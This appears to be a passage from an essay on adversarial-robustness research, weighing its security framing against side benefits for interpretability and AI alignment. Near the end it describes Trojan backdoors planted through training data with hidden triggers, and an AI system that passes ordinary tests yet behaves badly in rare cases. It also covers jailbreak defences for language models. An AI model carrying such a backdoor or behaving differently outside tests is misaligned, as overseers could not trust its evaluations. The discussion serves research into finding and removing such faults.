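Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is about 0.64. No future attack can overturn this result, whereas better attacks had shown by 2018 that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their designers reported. But the guarantee covers only the chosen ball. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that this was true of all certified defences at the time, and calls the norm ball useful for basic research but "not the real game".

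Researchers also learned from those broken defences how to test security claims. An evaluator should design an attack for the particular defence, because a standard attack may fail for reasons that a determined attacker can get around. Smith and colleagues explicitly took this lesson from research on adversarial examples, and applying it exposed weaknesses in privacy defences that had looked strong. Carlini and colleagues argue more broadly for worst-case tests. A model may be more accurate than people on ordinary inputs, yet an attacker can often push its accuracy below that of the least informed person, a weakness that average accuracy doesn't measure.

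Developers have also applied these methods to language models, with less success. Some train the models on known attacks, much as Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers on PGD examples. Others apply adversarial training to a model's internal activations instead of its input. According to Rando and colleagues, none of these defences offers quantifiable security, and some were less robust than their original tests suggested.

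They give several reasons why the problem is harder for language models. In the standard setting, an image attacker has a clear goal and a fixed limit on how much the image can change, and can follow a gradient through continuous pixel values. Someone trying to make a language model produce harmful text can write almost anything, in one message or over a long conversation. Text consists of separate tokens, which makes gradients much less useful for finding attacks, and the attacks people write by hand are still stronger than those found by automatic search. Deciding whether an attack succeeded also requires a judgement about what counts as harmful.

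Rando and colleagues consider norm-bounded robustness largely unsolved after a decade of work, but they still think scientific research needs problems like it. A precise limit and a clear measure of success let researchers compare defences and see when they have made no progress. They recommend similarly narrow problems for language models, and argue that if the field can't solve those, it has little hope of solving the broader ones.

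## Whether the side benefits justify the research

Other defenders of norm-bounded research point to what it revealed about learned representations, while critics doubt that this makes up for its limited use against real attackers. People in this debate often conflate three questions: whether the research was worthwhile, whether researchers were right to present it as security work, and whether they should continue it in the same form. The answers can differ, because research wrongly presented as security work can still produce valuable results, and researchers who have done worthwhile work on one project may eventually learn more from a different one.

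### Choosing what a network ignores

The best-known defence comes from Mądry's group at MIT, which included Tsipras, Santurkar, Engstrom and Ilyas. In 2019 the group published two blog posts under the title *Robustness Beyond Security*. The first starts from the observation that nobody can directly choose which features a network learns. A developer can, however, discourage features that people definitely don't use, by requiring that a tiny change to the image have only a small effect on the output:

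$$\|x-x'\|_2 \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x)-f(x')\| \le C\,\epsilon$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two images, $f$ is the network's output and $C$ is a constant. Adversarial training is a practical way to impose this rule, though only approximately and only near the training images.

Security is then one use of a more general tool. Engstrom and colleagues stress that the person training the network chooses which changes it should ignore. In his slides, Mądry lists rotations and other changes as alternatives to the norm ball, but argues that a robust network must handle small norm-bounded changes in any case. He recasts the adversary as a "human critic" who objects when a network relies on something people cannot see.

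Mądry's slides also argue that interpretable models require intervention at training time. They rename the classes "dog" and "cat" as "tap" and "toc" to show that, for a network, the images and labels have no meaning and test accuracy is the only goal. Nothing in such a task favours ears over a faint texture, and if the network has learned to rely on the texture, no later explanation can make it rely on ears.

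The first blog post gives an example of what such a network makes possible. The final layer computes the logit for class $c$ from the representation $R(x)$ as

$$f_c(x) = \sum_i W_{ci}\,R_i(x) + b_c$$

where $W_{ci}$ and $b_c$ are learned weights. When a robust network misclassifies a photograph, one can find the activation that contributes most to the wrong class and change the pixels to increase it. In one of the group's examples, an insect turned into a dog's eye. In another, an empty part of the picture became a dog's face. Such pictures suggest what the network mistook for a dog, though the post warns that sensitivity to a feature does not prove that the feature caused the error.

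The post concedes this argument's main weakness, which is that features nobody wants a network to use can also satisfy the stability rule. For example, robust networks rely on backgrounds.

The second post presents a single robust classifier as a viable alternative to more specialised methods for generating and editing images. That claim has not held up well, since dedicated generators make better images. The finding that a plain classifier could do these tasks at all has lasted better, and it revealed something about the classifier's representation. In another lecture, Mądry says that distances between robust representations tend to match perceived differences better, and Croce and colleagues later found the same for robust CLIP encoders.

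Mądry's slides also list drawbacks of robust training. It needs larger networks and more data, and may lower accuracy. The slides cite a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues about an artificial task in which one example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but a robust classifier needs a number of examples that grows with the number of dimensions just to do better than chance. Mądry responds by asking whether maximum accuracy is the right goal. The answer depends partly on values. A hospital might give up some accuracy for a network whose mistakes its doctors can understand, but a company that sorts holiday photographs probably would not.

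### Machine learning instead of security

Gilmer and colleagues end their critique by proposing that security papers should start from a realistic attacker. If a paper on small perturbations cannot do this, they say it should give another reason for the work and present it as a contribution to machine learning. Their critique does not cover perturbation research that aims to improve generalisation or imitate biology.

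Gilmer and colleagues concede that errors found by an attack are still errors and are worth removing if possible. They also suggest that clearer non-security motives would help explain why the work became so popular outside the security community. But they deny that having fewer such errors makes a deployed system more secure when nobody knows what its attackers can do. Their answer to the question about framing is therefore mostly negative, but they leave open whether the research was worthwhile.

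Goodfellow goes somewhat further in a footnote, where he argues that research on small perturbations is useful basic research when it illuminates fundamental techniques, shortcomings or advances in deep networks, and that it may later have implications for security. This defence clearly covers work that explains why adversarial training makes gradients readable, but it is harder to apply to a paper whose main result is a half-point gain in robust accuracy.

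Relabelling the work also means that researchers need a new reason to focus on errors inside a tiny norm ball rather than all the others a network makes. In a security paper, the threat of an attacker is supposed to justify that focus. Gilmer and colleagues collected photographs that ordinary people had used to fool Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. They included a traffic cone, a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. A better model of hot dogs would avoid these mistakes too, but robust accuracy within a norm ball does not count them.

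One good reason to study small perturbations is that they expose a network's reliance on patterns people cannot see, whereas anyone can see why a dachshund in a costume is confusing. But if that is the aim, robust accuracy is at best an indirect measure of success. It would make more sense to measure whether people can recognise a network's metamers, or whether its gradients mark the pixels it uses. For broader progress, Gilmer and colleagues recommend testing networks on families of changes held out from training. They say that a digit classifier able to withstand any change that leaves the digit readable would be exciting even without a security motive.

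### Benefits found afterwards

A harsher view is that researchers promoted the side benefits only after the security case had weakened. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a commentary on Gilmer and colleagues, calls the gains from this research "dubious" and asks why it attracted so much work. One reason it gives is convenience, since one short equation defines the problem and researchers don't need to know anything about the application. It adds that the papers are fun to read because a tiny change has an absurd effect and the results make human vision look good. These are plausible reasons for the number of papers, but they are little evidence of whether the findings are true or useful.

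The history only partly supports the charge. Mądry and colleagues gave security as their motive in 2017, and Tsipras and colleagues called the benefits "unexpected" a year later. In slides for a 2018 talk, Mądry still presented the link between robustness and interpretability as an open question. But the researchers who discovered adversarial examples had no security motive. Ross and Doshi-Velez also put interpretability next to robustness in the title of their 2017 paper, so readable networks were an early goal for some researchers.

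A benefit can be real even if nobody planned it. Selection is the more serious danger, because anyone who examines enough properties of robust networks will find some that look impressive. The best protection is to use tests that could easily have gone the other way. The transfer tests of Salman and colleagues and the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues on human viewers were both of this kind, and both favoured robust networks. Results on late-stage metamers and image backgrounds were less favourable, so the benefits are real but narrower than the early pictures suggested.

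### Whether cheaper methods would do

Even the benefits that are real may not require adversarial training. Random noise and input-gradient penalties also make gradients more readable, and diffusion models produce better images. Fort and Whitaker got recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP models by changing only the search method.

Robustness itself is harder to get without adversarial training. Gilmer and colleagues note that training on random changes has less effect than training on adversarial ones. Jabary (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, combined predictions from several layers of a ResNet and added nature-inspired noise during training. This showed promise, but Jabary concluded that "zero-cost robustness" is not yet achievable without adversarial training. That limitation matters less to someone who only wants readable gradients, since these appear at perturbation limits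 far too small for useful robustness.

A fair comparison would give every method the same amount of computation. Each PGD step adds two passes through the network to every update, so the methods differ widely in how much computation they need. The table shows how many times each method could go through the training images with the computation that seven-step adversarial training needs to go through them 100 times.

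| Training method | Passes per update | Rounds on the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 16 | 100 |
| Three-step PGD | 8 | 200 |
| Input-gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 5 | 320 |
| Random noise | 2 | 800 |

Training for 800 rounds would probably be a poor use of the budget, so the methods that need less compute should also be allowed a larger network or more images. Comparing all the methods after 100 rounds would hide most of the advantage of noise training.

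The comparison should also include the compute needed to use the network. With the settings of Kaur and colleagues, producing one image from a noise-smoothed classifier takes 6,000 gradients (300 steps with 20 noisy copies each). An adversarially trained network would need only 300 gradients for the same number of steps. When training on 1.28 million photographs for 90 rounds, noise training saves about 690 million passes compared with three-step PGD. But each generated image then takes 11,400 more passes, since a gradient requires two, so the saving is gone after about 60,000 images. Noise training therefore takes less total compute for a few experiments, but may not for a heavily used image editor.

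Equal computation would not be enough. The networks should also have the same architecture and training data, and researchers should try the same number of settings for each method, which Salman and colleagues did not do. Clean accuracy should be similar, or at least reported next to each benefit, because a method can make gradients more readable by giving up accuracy. If a benefit concerns human perception, the people judging it should not know which network produced which picture.

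Each benefit also needs to be compared with other ways of achieving it. A diffusion model can draw a more convincing dog than a robust classifier, but the picture does not show which features lead the classifier to label an image a dog. For explaining a classifier's decisions, the relevant alternatives to adversarial training are noise training, gradient penalties, and better ways of searching for images on a standard network.

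If noise training did better in such a comparison, researchers would have a good reason to change methods, but the result would be much weaker evidence that the earlier work on adversarial training was a waste. Kaur and colleagues tested a noise-smoothed classifier for readable gradients because researchers had already seen the effect in adversarially trained models.

### A measure that needs no attacker

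Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, makes a case for robustness that does not depend on security. Someone may believe they have trained a network to recognise birds when it has learned a strangely shaped set of images that leaves out many obvious birds and includes many obvious non-birds. Adversarial examples reveal the mismatch. On this view, robustness measures how closely a learned concept matches the human one.

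The mismatch matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. Suppose a system uses a learned function to score how good actions are, then searches an enormous number of possible actions for the highest score. The function may be right about almost every ordinary action, but the search will favour unusual actions that the function overrates, even if nobody is hostile. Gilmer and colleagues likewise connect adversarial examples with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

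Davis uses an artificial example, created by Gilmer and colleagues in separate work, to show how high accuracy can hide a wrong concept. The points of one class lie on a sphere of radius 1 and those of the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. The classifier's boundary is an ellipsoid, which one can write as

$$\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2 = 1$$

Points with a sum above 1 count as "outer". The classifier is perfect only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. Suppose there are 500 dimensions, and half the values of $\alpha_i$ are 0.3 and half are 1.3, so all of them are outside this range. A random point's length is still spread almost evenly over the dimensions, so its sum depends mostly on the average $\alpha_i$, which is 0.8. The sum is about 0.8 for inner points and 1.35 for outer ones, and the classifier gets fewer than one random point in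 a billion wrong.

Someone searching for errors can find them easily. On an axis with $\alpha_i = 1.3$, the inner point has a sum of 1.3, so the classifier labels it "outer". On an axis with $\alpha_i = 0.3$, the outer point has a sum of about 0.5, so the classifier labels it "inner". In the actual experiment, a network trained on a million points made no errors on 10 million random samples, although most axes of its ellipsoid were wrong.

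Researchers disagree about how far training can close such gaps. Davis quotes a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to keep producing "weird squiggles" that more computing power alone would not remove. He still favoured giving Goodfellow a billion dollars to work on the problem if Goodfellow could use it productively. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably make a network robust if the network had enough capacity and data.

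Davis leans towards Christiano, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues' images changed people's answers as well as the network's. Later evidence is more mixed, and neither prediction has clearly failed. Robust accuracy has risen a great deal, but even the most robust networks assign high confidence to many images that look meaningless to people.

### Objections to the alignment case

One of several objections in the essay's comments was that adversarial training only treats symptoms, because it makes a network rely less on certain features without making it learn as humans do. Adversarially trained networks' greater reliance on backgrounds supports this objection, because it suggests that training against one kind of unwanted feature can encourage another.

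The same commenter raised a deeper problem. Adversarial training needs a list of the changes an attacker may make and a correct label for every changed example. With small changes to photographs, the norm ball provides the list, and the original label nearly always still applies. But if a system is judging how good a possible future would be, nobody knows how to measure distance so that nearby futures are equally good. Asking people to label each case would be slow, and a powerful search might find cases that mislead people too. This is a strong objection to norm-bounded training as a solution to alignment, but a much weaker one to the claim that adversarial examples are evidence of a gap.

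Another commenter doubted that the categories people care about have smooth boundaries. For example, whether a business plan will make money may depend on tiny details. Davis replied that a network can learn a boundary that isn't smooth. The worry is that a model may judge normal plans accurately and still be easy to fool with an artificial one. That reply seems right, but the objection limits how well the norm ball works as a measure, because a small change can sometimes alter the correct answer.

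The gap might also shrink without adversarial training. A commenter pointed to a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters that favoured shape over texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Davis's critic asked whether size alone had caused this or whether researchers had also been trying to improve that score. The commenter accepted that such networks still have adversarial examples, but expected these examples to look less strange to people. If so, larger networks trained in the ordinary way may gain some of the readable features that researchers now use adversarial training to produce.

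Worst-case failures also occur where no norm ball applies. In a podcast interview, Filan (2023) described an adversary that FAR, an AI safety research group, had trained to beat the best Go programs. The adversary was otherwise so weak that a person could beat it after a day or two of learning the game, and decent players could copy its strategy. The rules of Go determine who wins, so nobody can dispute that the programs lost. The example strengthens the case for searching for worst-case errors, but not for restricting the search to small pixel changes.

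### Robust networks as objects of study

Filan's guest was Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who works on adversarial attacks and interpretability. Casper argued that the two subjects are inseparable, partly because more robust networks are easier to interpret. Relying on the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, he called non-robust features "kind of the enemy of interpretability" because people cannot easily put them into words.

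Casper's other example is the Trojan, a hidden weakness that someone plants by tampering with the training data. The network behaves normally until it sees a particular trigger. Finding the trigger is an interpretability problem, and removing its effect is a robustness problem. Casper compares this with an AI system that behaves well in every ordinary test but badly in rare situations. Average accuracy would not reveal either problem, so methods for studying worst cases could be useful even if no real attacker ever keeps their changes within a norm ball.

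Filan questioned how far non-robust features limit human understanding. A mathematical pattern can look random until someone finds a proof that makes it obvious, and people might come to understand these features in a similar way. Casper agreed that they might, but said it would probably require describing networks in different basic terms. Work on superposition is one attempt at this. If it succeeds on standard networks, robust ones will lose some of their value as objects of study.

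Adversarial training changes the features a network uses, so researchers who study a robust network to understand a standard one may miss the patterns that make the standard one fail. Their findings apply directly only if people deploy the robust network and accept its lower accuracy. Otherwise, the findings are mainly useful as a comparison that helps identify what the standard network relies on.

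Casper wants researchers to judge interpretability tools by whether they help to find and fix problems, since otherwise it is hard to tell if the field is making progress. Few of the results on robust networks meet that standard yet. The MIT group's pictures of insects turning into dogs' eyes suggest why a network made a mistake, but the group's post does not report correcting the network and testing it again. A more direct test of whether readable features are worth their drawbacks would be to plant known faults in standard and robust networks and ask people to find and repair them.
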